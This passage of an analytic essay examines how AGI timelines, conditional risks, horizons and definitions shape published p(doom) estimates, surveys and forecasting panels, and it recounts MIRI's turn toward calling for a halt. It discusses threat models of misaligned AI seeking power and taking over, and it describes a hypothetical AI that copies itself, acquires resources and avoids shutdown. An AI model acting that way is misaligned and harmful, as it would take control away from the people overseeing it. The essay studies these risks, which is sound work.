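| Before 2025 | 65% | 1% | 0.65 | 0% | 0 |
| 2025–2030 | 60% | 8% | 4.80 | 50% | 30.00 |
| 2030–2040 | 55% | 28% | 15.40 | 30% | 16.50 |
| 2040–2060 | 50% | 25% | 12.50 | 15% | 7.50 |
| After 2060 | 45% | 38% | 17.10 | 5% | 2.25 |
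| Total | | 100% | 50.45 | 100% | 56.25 |

Lifland's p(doom) depended heavily on the cut-off date for AGI's arrival. His total was 50.45%, but only 5.45 percentage points of that came from AGI arriving before 2030. The same forecast would have given about 21% if he had counted only AGI arriving before 2040, and about 33% with a 2060 cut-off.

The invented timeline raises the total by less than six points, from about 50% to 56%, but it raises the part from AGI arriving before 2030 more than fivefold, from 5.45 points to 30. With these conditional risks, a shorter timeline mostly changes when the danger comes. In both timelines, the chances of arrival add up to 100%, so the total is an average of the conditional risks, weighted by those chances. Lifland's conditional risks all lie between 45% and 65%, so his total could fall outside that range only if AGI might never arrive, which would lower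 it. Someone who heard only the two totals would not guess how much the near-term part had grown.

For the same reason, an undated p(doom) barely changes when a forecast of early AGI turns out wrong. Suppose a forecaster used the invented timeline, which gives AGI an even chance of arriving by 2030, and 2030 comes without AGI. If the forecaster removes the periods that have passed and scales up the probabilities for the rest, p(doom) falls only from 56.25% to 52.5%.

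### Steeper and shallower slopes

A shorter AGI timeline raises the total risk more when the conditional risk falls more steeply with later arrival. Lifland's conditional risk is 15 percentage points higher for AGI arriving in 2025–2030 than for AGI arriving after 2060, so moving ten points of probability from the later period to the earlier one adds only 1.5 points to his total. If the gap were 57 points, the same change would add 5.7 points.

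Dozens of other people answered Lifland's questions. The next table combines the conditional risks given by four of them with each of the two timelines from the previous table. Their own timelines were probably different, so the totals are not their forecasts. Kokotajlo is the director of the AI Futures Project, Ryan Greenblatt is an AI safety researcher, and the last two names are usernames.

| Respondent | Conditional risk, from earliest arrival to latest | Total with Lifland's timeline | Total with the invented timeline |
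|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland | 65, 60, 55, 50, 45% | 50% | 56% |
| Kokotajlo | 95, 90, 75, 50, 50% | 61% | 78% |
| Greenblatt | 73, 53, 41, 30, 28% | 35% | 45% |
| tamera | 75, 67, 50, 20, 10% | 29% | 52% |
| sbowman | 25, 18, 15, 35, 45% | 32% | 21% |

The earlier timeline nearly doubles tamera's estimate of the total risk, so to tamera, news of faster progress would mean that humanity is less likely to survive, as well as that the danger will come sooner. The same news would lower the estimate of sbowman, who thought AGI would be most dangerous if it came late. Most respondents gave higher risks for earlier arrival, but they were a self-selected group on two forums. Their answers show how differently people think the risk depends on the date, but they aren't evidence of who is right.

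With Lifland's timeline, tamera's and sbowman's estimates give almost the same total risk, 29% and 32%, but the two have opposite views about whether people should hope for more time. If both learned that AGI would arrive in 2028, tamera's estimate would rise to 67% and sbowman's would fall to 18%.

### The delay between AGI and catastrophe

Lifland's periods cover when AGI arrives, and the catastrophe could come later. Suppose it always came exactly five years after AGI. In the invented timeline, the 30 percentage points of risk from AGI arriving between 2025 and 2030 would be the risk of a catastrophe between 2030 and 2035. The risk of a catastrophe before 2030 would be zero, although the risk from AGI built before 2030 would still be 30%. To date the catastrophe, a forecaster also has to estimate the delay after AGI arrives, and many p(doom) figures don't include that estimate.

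Lifland made a similar distinction when a reader asked whether his table implied that a misaligned AGI must cause a catastrophe. He replied that he was not confident the first misaligned AGI would be enough to cause one, especially if "AGI" meant something fairly weak. But he thought people very likely had to solve alignment at some point, because they would need powerful aligned AI to achieve humanity's potential. On that view, never solving alignment could itself be an existential catastrophe, one with no particular date. Another reader asked which definition of AGI he was using, and nobody in the thread answered. The definition affects both sets of numbers in the formula, because a weak AGI would arrive earlier and probably be less dangerous.

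### Whether early AGI is more dangerous

Lifland explained why his conditional risks fell only gently. He divided his 50% chance of success into three parts:

- 10 points for futures in which alignment turns out to be fairly easy and ordinary safety work is enough.
- 20 points for futures in which researchers solve it through hard technical work, probably with a lot of help from weaker AI systems.
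- 20 points for futures in which they also need governments and companies to slow down, so that they can study systems that are useful but not yet too dangerous.

He thought the arrival date hardly mattered to the easy futures. It mattered most to those that depend on technical work, since a longer wait gives the field time to grow and do more research. The model of research time describes this effect. He wasn't sure that extra time would help governments and companies slow down. It would probably bring more warning shots (AI failures that do harm but that people survive and learn from), but by then developers with no concern for alignment might be in the lead.

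Kokotajlo expected a much steeper slope, and had argued for it a year earlier in a discussion with Joe Carlsmith. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) put the chance of AI permanently disempowering humanity by 2070 at only about 10%, even if it became possible to build dangerously capable systems and companies had strong reasons to do so. He expected developers to catch many alignment problems in testing and to hesitate before releasing systems they did not trust. He also expected a good number of warning shots before any enormous failure.

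Kokotajlo thought this reasoning did not hold if such systems arrived by 2035, and he put the chance of catastrophe in that case at 50% or more. He expected no warning shots, and influential people would have less time to start taking the danger seriously. He expected governments and companies to be about as competent as they were in 2021, when he was unimpressed by how they were handling Covid. He also expected that if AGI came early, developers could make it far more capable just by scaling it up a bit further, which would leave little time to study it. He conceded that an early AI was no more likely than a late one to deceive people or want to disempower them, but he thought it would be able to do so sooner after people first saw what they had built.

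Carlsmith was less convinced that alignment would be hard once people could build such systems, or that misaligned systems would be attractive to use. He also doubted that progress would be very fast afterwards if the systems arrived by 2035. Even if developers could build the first dangerous systems by making existing ones bigger, he did not think they could necessarily move quickly to systems far better than people at nearly everything. He expected warning shots whether the systems came before or after 2035. He was also more hopeful that people would prevent the worst failures, though he agreed that the handling of Covid was instructive.

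There are also reasons to think early arrival is safer. Chips get cheaper and know-how spreads, as in the first premise of Yudkowsky's argument, so an AGI that comes early may have fewer competitors close behind it. One LessWrong commenter estimated that it cost about $200,000 to train an AI with roughly as much computation as a human brain performs in a lifetime, and expected the price to fall to about $30,000 within five years. At that rate far more groups could afford to experiment, though computation alone doesn't produce AGI. If only three companies can build AGI, they may be able to agree on a pause even if thirty companies could not.

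Spare hardware could also make late arrival more dangerous. If the first AGI needs most of the world's best chips, its developer can run only a few copies and must wait for new factories to run many more. If researchers find the right method decades later, when powerful chips are plentiful, the developer could run a huge number of copies at once or make the system much larger within days. People would then have less time between the first worrying system and an overwhelming one. Lifland may have meant something like this when he wrote that, under certain assumptions, longer timelines could mean less time with strong systems.

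AGI that arrives soon would also probably resemble today's AI, so research on current models would be more likely to apply to it. This is one of the few ways the arrival date affects the argument in Carlsmith's report.

I think the reasons to expect early AGI to be more dangerous outweigh the opposing reasons only if timelines are very short, when institutions have almost no chance to prepare.

 

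None of these conditional risks measures what a deliberate delay would achieve. Suppose AGI is either easy or hard to build. If it is easy, it arrives early, improves very fast and causes a catastrophe 70% of the time. If it is hard, it arrives late, improves slowly and causes one 40% of the time. A forecaster would give a higher risk for early arrival, but if governments held back the easy kind for twenty years and nobody used the time, the risk would still be 70%. Kokotajlo's point about rapid scaling is partly an example of this, because early arrival would be a sign that scaling works very well. But extra years could help with the problems he raises about warning shots and unprepared institutions.

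### Two estimates for 2070

Carlsmith chose 2070 as his horizon to keep in mind that he and many of his readers, or their children, should live to see whether he was right. He avoided the term AGI and instead considered systems that can make plans, understand what they could do with more power, and outperform the best people at tasks such as science, hacking or military strategy.

His main argument has six steps, and the probability of each assumes the earlier ones are true. He gave 65% to such systems becoming possible and affordable by 2070, 80% to strong incentives to build them, and 40% to aligned ones being much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use. He then gave 65% to misaligned systems seeking power and doing over a trillion dollars of damage, 40% to their power-seeking growing until they had disempowered nearly everyone, and 95% to this disempowerment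 being an existential catastrophe. The product is about 5%. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to over 10%.

Soares replied in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021), using a shorter version of the argument from Carlsmith's appendix.

| Step, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 85% |
| Aligned ones are much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive | 35% | 95% |
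| Misaligned systems disempower humanity, causing an existential catastrophe | 20% | 95% |
| All three | About 5% | 77% |

Timelines explain very little of this gap. If Carlsmith had accepted Soares's 85% probability that the systems arrive by 2070, his total would have risen only to about 6%. If Soares had accepted Carlsmith's 65%, his total would have fallen to about 59%. Assuming the systems do arrive by then, Carlsmith puts the risk at 7% and Soares puts it at 90%.

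Soares and Carlsmith still disagreed about timelines. Soares thought that AI had probably come further since 1970 than it still had to go, and that experts could no longer name specific obstacles that had to be overcome before AGI. Carlsmith answered that neuroscience had also made more than fifty years of impressive progress and might still be less than halfway to simulating a human brain. He also doubted that anyone understood AGI well enough to recognise the obstacles.

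Soares and Carlsmith's larger disagreement was about how much time researchers would have with dangerous systems before someone used one recklessly. Soares's pessimism depended on alignment taking longer than the gap between the first sufficiently capable AGI and somebody deploying one, not on alignment being harder than any problem people had solved before. Carlsmith expected years of useful work with increasingly relevant systems, as well as help from AI tools. Soares thought that how well people had prepared before this final period mattered much more than whether it lasted three months or three years.

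Soares's figures leave a 23% chance of reaching 2070 without this kind of catastrophe. About 15 points of that are the chance that the systems won't have arrived by then, and only about 8 are the chance that they will have arrived without causing one. He said that most of humanity's chance came from having more time than he expected, and he would give much better odds if AGI came after 2070. So his pessimism depends heavily on when AGI arrives, even though his estimate covers half a century.

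An estimate of the risk by 2070 counts a world without AGI in 2070 as safe, even though that world may face a catastrophe in 2071. Carlsmith wrote that his estimate would be higher for a later date, or if he assumed that sufficiently advanced systems get built. In *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Lifland objected to Carlsmith's framing because he thought that asking how people might avoid a catastrophe could lead them to underestimate the risk. He preferred to ask how humanity could reach a state in which one was extremely unlikely.

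Carlsmith warned readers not to rely on his exact figure. His total ranged from about 1% to about 40% when he used low and high values for each step, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. Soares suspected that breaking an argument into many steps pushes the answer down because people hesitate to give any single step a very high probability, so even his own 77% seemed a bit low to him. Carlsmith reworked the argument with fewer steps to address this worry and still got about 5%, though he admitted he was used to thinking in terms of the original six.

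### What a low figure can mean

Ord's estimate comes from *The Precipice*, his 2020 book about threats to humanity's future. According to *Critical review of The Precipice*, he put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at one in six, and attributed about ten percentage points of that to unaligned AI. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* points out that he does not seem to say exactly what he counts as unaligned AI.

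A 10% risk over a century could reflect any of these views, which use invented numbers:

| Chance that AGI arrives within the century | Conditional risk | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 10% |
| 50% | 20% | 10% |
| 11% | 90% | 10% |

Someone with the view in the bottom row is as pessimistic about alignment as Soares but doubts that AGI is coming. So a low p(doom) is reassuring about alignment only if the person also expects AGI to arrive before the horizon.

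One LessWrong commenter suspected that many people keep their p(doom) below 50% mainly because they don't expect superintelligence soon, rather than because they think it would be safe. This doesn't describe Carlsmith, who thought dangerous systems were more likely than not by 2070 and still gave a low conditional risk. The commenter offered no data on how many people it does describe, but an interviewer could easily check by asking people separately for the chance that AGI arrives by a stated year and the chance of catastrophe if it does.

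### Dying, losing control and a bad future

Even two people with the same timeline and horizon may be estimating different events. Christiano found that listeners misunderstood the figures he gave on a podcast, so in 2023 he published a list of separate estimates, in which "powerful AI" means AI capable enough to make human labour obsolete.

| Event | Christiano's probability in 2023 |
|---|---|
| AI takes over | 22% |
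| Most people die within ten years of powerful AI, from any cause | 20% |
| Humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% |

He divided the 22% into 15 points for a takeover by AI that people build and 7 for a takeover by smarter AI that those systems build. He thought most people would survive many takeovers, so takeovers account for 11 of the 20 points for mass death. The other 9 are for causes such as a more destructive war, as a direct result of AI or during the rapid change that follows it. The 46% combines the 22 points for takeover, the 9 for death from other causes, and 15 for other lasting damage, such as a permanent dystopia.

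A reader could therefore quote Christiano's p(doom) as 20%, 22% or 46%, depending on which event they mean. He asked people not to take the precision of these numbers seriously, since he might say 50% one day and 33% the next without learning anything new.

Two of his three horizons start when powerful AI arrives rather than in a calendar year, so converting them into a risk by 2040 requires a timeline for its arrival. Suppose there is a 30% chance of powerful AI by 2030, and the 46% applies whenever it arrives. Arrival by 2030 would then contribute about 14 percentage points to the risk of irreversible damage by 2040, and powerful AI built in the 2030s could add more.

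A commenter on Christiano's list described how much the different measures can diverge. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, had said in an interview that his p(doom) was about 12% and that the chance of human extinction by 2050 was 9% or more. The commenter's own p(doom) was 60%, but they put extinction by 2050 at only about 10%. The two nearly agreed about extinction by 2050 but differed over other outcomes, including later disasters and bad futures that people survive. The commenter thought Buterin's figures were hard to defend together, because they imply that at least three-quarters of all AI catastrophes would be extinctions by 2050.

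In 2023, Christiano also estimated that AI built by people would have about a 50% chance of taking over if nobody tried to prevent it, compared with 15% given the efforts he expected. In November 2026 he gave a similar estimate, a "coin flip", for a world that builds AI as fast and as easily as it can, though the two conditions differ slightly.

He gave a one in three chance of sufficiently powerful superintelligence within a year and a 10% chance of a takeover in that year. If he assumed the same pace of development for both estimates, the risk of a takeover given such superintelligence is roughly 30%. This is higher than his 15% or 22% from 2023 but lower than his figure for a world that takes no precautions. The comparison is rough, especially since he said his numbers vary a lot from day to day. It still suggests that his 2026 warning was due in large part to how soon he thought such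 systems could arrive, and not only to greater pessimism about alignment.

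## What surveys and forecasting panels report

In surveys and forecasting panels, many people answer the same question, which reduces the confusion over dates and definitions that makes individual estimates easy to misread. Still, the median answers to questions about human extinction or a comparable catastrophe range from one in a million to about 50%. Much of that range comes from differences in who answered, what the question counted as a catastrophe and what period it covered.

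### Sceptics and worried experts

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute had 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI risk debate it for eight weeks. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes two groups of 11. The sceptical group had nine superforecasters and two subject experts. The other group were experts worried about AI, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by other effective altruists.

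The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The study defined this strictly, as either human extinction or a collapse so severe that for at least a million years the population stays below one million or the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year. An AI takeover that left billions of people alive in a working economy would not count. The question about the next thousand years used a looser definition, which also included a misaligned AI halving the population and AI driving people's own ratings of their well-being below 4 out of 10.

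| Question | Sceptics' median | Worried experts' median |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, after eight weeks | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI that beats human thinking in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

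The debate changed few minds. Six of the worried experts lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed this to the attention AI had started to get from politicians and the public after the release of GPT-4, not to anything the sceptics had said.

Both groups were almost sure that powerful AI would arrive this century, so doubts about its arrival don't explain the gap. Dividing each group's risk by its probability of arrival gives a rough conditional risk of 0.13% for the sceptics and 23% for the worried experts. The sceptics instead doubted that such AI would soon run the world. They expected people to stay in charge for centuries after machines could outthink them, partly because they assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The worried experts started from the observation that less intelligent species often die out when a more intelligent one arrives, as humans did on most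 continents.

The worried experts' estimate is more than 160 times the sceptics' for the period to 2100, but only a third higher over a thousand years. Part of this narrowing must come from the looser list of harms used for the longer period. If the sceptics had spread their 30% evenly over the millennium, about 2.3 percentage points would fall before 2100, nearly twenty times their estimate of existential catastrophe by then. They must therefore have thought that the additional harms were much more likely than extinction or collapse, or that the danger would grow after 2100, or both. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, who broadly shared the worried experts' views, thought extinction was perhaps a fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes in general.

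The groups nearly agree that AI may eventually do terrible harm, but they disagree about when, so their agreement is little help to someone deciding what to do in the next ten years. The sceptics did have some concern about the near term, though, and one of them remarked that their side considered a 1% risk high.

Rosenberg and colleagues also looked for events before 2030 that would bring the groups closer to agreement. One of the best they found was a finding by METR or a similar group that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics found theoretical arguments for the danger unpersuasive but said a demonstration of this kind would make them more concerned. If no such finding came by 2030, the worried experts would be less worried. On average, learning whether this happened would close only about 5% of the gap between the groups.

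### Forecasts for 2030, 2050 and 2100

This project followed a larger tournament that the institute ran from June to October 2022, in which superforecasters and subject experts estimated several threats to humanity. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of all people within five years. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, the superforecasters' median estimate of the probability of a catastrophe caused by AI was 0.01% by 2030 and 2.13% by 2100. Their median for extinction caused by AI by 2030 was one in a million. They thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100, but that AI was roughly ten times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction by both 2050 and 2100.

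The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that these participants also hardly influenced each other, although the institute offered money for persuading others. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, which later scored the tournament's short-range questions, found almost no correlation between people's accuracy and their views on risk by 2100, so the scores don't show which side forecasts better. The next set of questions won't have answers until 2030.

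These figures are now mainly of historical interest, because all the participants gave them before ChatGPT was released. The institute's current panel, whose AGI forecasts centre on mid-century, answered similar questions between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* kept the threshold of 10% of humanity and asked for the risk in two scenarios. By 2030, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers in the slow scenario, but it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks in the rapid one.

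| Median expert's chance of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The lower row is especially relevant to short-timeline pessimism because it assumes that AI equals the best humans by 2030, as early as the pessimists expect. Even then, the median expert gives a 95% chance that no such catastrophe happens in the following twenty years. Yudkowsky would expect nearly everyone to be dead well before the twenty years were over. These experts have longer timelines than he does, and most of them also reject his view of what happens after such AI arrives.

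The question counts only deaths, so it leaves out part of what pessimists fear. By Christiano's 2023 estimates, about half of AI takeovers would leave most people alive for at least ten years. But even if the panel thought takeovers without mass death were as likely as catastrophes with it, doubling its 5% estimate would give only 10% by 2050.

In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it gives governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would be large enough to kill 10% of humanity. Some expected smaller incidents to serve as warnings and lead to protective rules first.

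### How large a catastrophe has to be

The panel thought smaller disasters were much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 an event driven by AI would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. The superforecasters said 70% and the public 35%. The experts gave a 25% chance that such an event, if it happens, comes by 2031, which implies about a 16% chance of one by then.

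Another large panel used the word "catastrophic" for harms of roughly this size. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a Delphi study, in which experts answer in several rounds and see a summary of the group's views between rounds. Nearly all of its 272 participants had at least two years' experience working on AI risk, though only nine said they worked for a leading AI company. They judged 24 kinds of risk over the period from 2025 to 2030. According to the project's summary page, 18 of the 24 risks have a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome if business continues as usual, and five still do if people take practical precautions.

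Catastrophe here means either more than a million deaths or a financial loss of more than $100 billion, so a careless summary such as "experts see a 10% chance of AI catastrophe within five years" could be mistaken for a forecast of mass death. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025. Five years at that rate would pass the financial threshold, although AI would not be responsible for all of those losses.

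The Delphi experts also seem more pessimistic than the institute's panel about harms of similar size. If the 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one would be 85%. The risks certainly overlap, and they include slow harms such as inequality and unemployment, which the institute's question about a single event would not cover. These differences may explain much of the gap between 85% and 16%.

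### What AI researchers say

Far more people have answered a series of surveys by the research group AI Impacts, which writes to researchers who have published in leading AI conferences and journals. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues collected 2,778 responses in October 2023 and reported them in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They asked for the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", using three wordings of the question and giving each person only one.

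| Cause and horizon in the question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no date | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI, no date | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high answers.

Adding a 100-year limit left the median unchanged, and the small drop in the mean could be chance. Researchers may expect nearly all the danger to come this century, or they may have given their general impression of AI without thinking much about the date. We can't compare their answers with the pessimists' without knowing how much of the 5% they would place in the next five or ten years, and the survey answers don't show this.

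The second version of the question gives more reason for doubt. Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could destroy humanity, so it cannot be more likely than all of them together. Yet people asked about loss of control gave higher figures than people asked about AI advances in general, as also happened in 2022. Mentioning a specific cause apparently makes disaster easier to imagine.

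Researchers gave lower estimates when they weren't asked directly for the probability of extinction. One question had them assume that machines would one day outperform people at everything, then divide 100% among outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad. They gave extremely bad outcomes, such as extinction, a mean of 9%. That assumption should raise the estimate, if anything, so the figure is probably lower because they saw the good outcomes on the same list. Grace and colleagues cite a larger effect from another study, in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of almost a million depending on how they were asked. Those who first saw the odds of other rare events gave much lower numbers.

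AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3% on the general question. The doubled median overstates the change, since the mean rose by only about two points. People tend to answer with round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when a few answers change. With all three wordings combined, 51% of the 1,489 respondents gave at least 10%. In 2023 the share was between 41% and 51%, depending on the wording.

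The 2024 survey replaces the 2023 one, but its answers were more than 18 months old when it was published and reflect nothing that happened in 2025 or 2026. The survey also probably includes too few researchers from the leading companies, which now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds its participants.

Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports a more recent and far smaller poll, in which the news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers in early October 2026. Of these, 30% said it was very plausible that AI able to improve itself could pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33% said it was somewhat plausible. Unlike the larger surveys, this poll asked about a short horizon, but "plausible" might mean a 2% chance to one person and 40% to another.

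Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put the AI Impacts question to 241 models. Their answer matches the researchers' latest median but doesn't independently support it because, as Kauk points out, the models have probably learned from published polls of experts.

### Who chooses to answer

Different groups would answer even identical questions differently. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of people attending a talk on the subject at Harvard. Before the event, their median answer was in the 40–60% range and their mean was 50.5%, compared with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% among the AI researchers surveyed in 2023.

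The audience had chosen to attend an event about AI destroying humanity, so the result is weak evidence of opinion at Harvard, and weaker still of public opinion. The organisers had also changed the question by offering ranges instead of asking for a number and by adding the word "unimpeded" in brackets. The ranges can account for only a few points of the gap. The added word could account for much more, because anyone who read it as "if nobody does anything to stop it" was estimating a conditional risk. Christiano's 2023 estimate of takeover roughly tripled when he supposed that nobody tried to prevent it, and the Harvard mean is about three times the researchers'. More than two years of AI progress between the surveys may also have widened the gap.

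People who work on the problem also differ from AI researchers at large. In 2021, Bensinger surveyed people working on long-term risks from AI and posted the answers as *Existential risk from AI survey results*. All five respondents from MIRI thought a catastrophe more likely than not, while the median AI researcher in the 2022 and 2023 surveys said 5%. Some gap was to be expected, because Bensinger asked about any future worth far less than it could have been, which covers more than extinction. His respondents had also chosen their careers partly because they thought the risk was high. One commenter described a pressure to give lower estimates. In a similar survey the year before, the commenter had answered 65%, where respected effective altruists might say 10%, and had felt uneasy about making the community look weird. Others who felt the same may have given estimates lower than they believed.

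AI Impacts' surveys may overstate how worried AI researchers are. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the field's main scientific association, says he declined to take part because many of the questions took a doomer's perspective. If other sceptics did the same, the average risk estimates are too high. Only about 15% of those invited took part in 2023 and 10% in 2024, so the effect could be large. Katja Grace, who has led all four surveys, replied to critics in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings had made the method look less robust than it is.

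Some pessimists suspect that AI researchers give low figures because they don't know the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) gives this some support, as its survey found that many skilled AI experts had encountered few of the basic concepts of AI safety. In Grace's survey, those who had thought more about the risks gave higher estimates, though this may be because people who are already worried have more reason to think about them. The explanation fits the institute's sceptics less well. A typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the group could summarise the other side's arguments well, but its median estimate barely moved.

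### Lists of famous people's figures

News reports often list the p(doom) figures of well-known people together as if they were answers to one survey. Many such figures appeared in the autumn of 2026. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) quotes Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks. A note in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) gives three more figures, from Hubinger, Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI.

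| Person | Chance of human extinction | Horizon | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | 10% | Ten years | None stated |
| Hubinger | Over 10% | Ten years | None stated |
| Irving | About 50% | None stated | None stated |
| Williams, as reported | 70% | Three years | No regulation or coordinated slowdown |

Without dates, Irving's 50% and Hinton's 10% are little guide to which of them is more worried. A 10% risk per decade, continued at the same rate, would add up to 65% over a century, which is more than Irving's 50%. If Irving meant a century and spread the risk evenly, his estimate for the next three years would be about 2%, though he may well have meant something much sooner. These calculations assume a steady risk, which is unlikely because the risk from AI depends on when dangerous systems arrive.

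The most important missing detail is the horizon. In the institute's 2026 panel, moving the date from 2030 to 2100 multiplied the median expert's risk estimate by 10 in the rapid-progress scenario and by 25 in the slow one. Switching from slow to rapid progress multiplied the estimate for 2100 by only five. The next most important detail is the condition attached to an estimate, because Williams's 70% is compatible with a much lower overall estimate if he thinks regulation or a slowdown is likely.

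Averaging such a list would not help, because journalists and campaigners choose who is on it. Irving gave his estimate in a series of filmed interviews by the nonprofit Palisade Research. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade openly says the sample is not representative. Palisade found people through its own contacts, those with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview, and members of safety teams are overrepresented.

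## From solving alignment to delaying AGI

Someone who expects alignment research to finish too late can look for ways to speed it up, try to delay AGI, or plan around the time left. MIRI spent years looking for faster research and now campaigns to delay AGI. Other researchers with equally short timelines have written plans for the time they expect to have.

Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because he assumed greater intelligence would bring greater morality. When he examined this assumption, he decided he had been completely wrong, and around 2003 the organisation turned to alignment. It later spent several years building a community of people concerned about existential risk, and in 2013 it took up theoretical research on how an intelligent agent should reason.

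### The research push of 2017

In 2017 MIRI moved most of its effort to a more ambitious, engineering-heavy programme. It hoped to find a foundation for powerful AI that did not depend on training neural networks and that would let people follow the system's reasoning. MIRI kept most of the work private for fear of speeding up AI development, so outsiders had little chance to judge its progress.

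In December 2019 MIRI reported steady progress but disappointing concrete results. A year later, MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) gave Soares's judgment that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He did not know whether the team had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong.

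The deadline was part of the reason for stopping. Soares wrote that if alignment researchers' work is going slowly enough, they would do better to drop it and start something with a real chance of shaping the first AGI.

After the decision, some staff left, some tried to rescue the programme, and others looked for new directions. MIRI listed three options for itself: hosting several research approaches at once, committing to an entirely new one, or carrying ideas from the 2017 work into a later plan. All three were ways of solving alignment, and none involved asking anyone to stop building AI. MIRI's leaders also remained quite pessimistic about other groups' proposals, so they saw little point in joining a more popular programme.

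### Doubts about public fear

Nine months later, a participant in Yudkowsky's chatroom asked whether it would be hopeless to frighten the public enough to make every AGI project difficult. Yudkowsky replied partly by asking what a short delay would be for. According to *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, he also expected such a campaign to use up a great deal of goodwill. If somebody then made a breakthrough in alignment, the public might be too frightened to let any project use it. Or officials might use the fear to argue for building their own AGI first, and he thought a government project would be much harder to improve than DeepMind.

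The participant pointed out that public opposition to genetically modifying humans had probably slowed that research by more than three months. Yudkowsky thought the example supported his side, arguing that the public had rejected every use of the technology, including good ones, and had driven the science into other countries. He did not want to dismiss the whole strategy, but nobody had described how it would succeed.

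At the time, he wanted a place to do secret research. He had a few machine learning ideas to test, and he thought anyone hoping to exploit a breakthrough would need a sizeable team of trusted people who did not publish. He suggested that Anthropic might let him work with five particular employees on a project closed off from the rest of the company.

### The call for a worldwide halt

In March 2023, shortly after an open letter proposed a six-month pause, Yudkowsky called in TIME magazine for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large AI training runs. He thought six months was far too short. Getting from the first idea of AI to the systems of 2023 had taken more than 60 years, he wrote, and making superhuman AI safe could easily take half as long.

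He wanted governments to shut down the largest clusters of AI chips, track every GPU sold, and cap the computing power that anyone, including militaries, could use for training, lowering the cap as training methods improved. He said that if a country outside the agreement built a large cluster, other countries should be willing to destroy it by airstrike, even at some risk of war.

Yudkowsky's change of position may not be the reversal it seems, because in 2021 he was discussing a much shorter delay. The question then was whether fear of AI could delay AGI by a few months or perhaps two years. Still, in the simple model of research time given earlier, even decades of delay help little for someone who thinks a finished solution would probably fail on the first critical try.

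Yudkowsky and Soares therefore think humanity should not attempt alignment at its present level of intelligence. They would use the time gained by delaying AGI to make humans smarter, for instance by improving the brain or running copies of human minds on computers, and then leave alignment to these more capable people. If that worked, the solution would be more likely to hold up, and there would be more years to find it.

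The public's reaction had also surprised Yudkowsky. Friends told him that when people outside the industry first heard that AGI might kill everyone, they tended to say that maybe nobody should build it. He wrote that this gave him "a tiny flash of hope".

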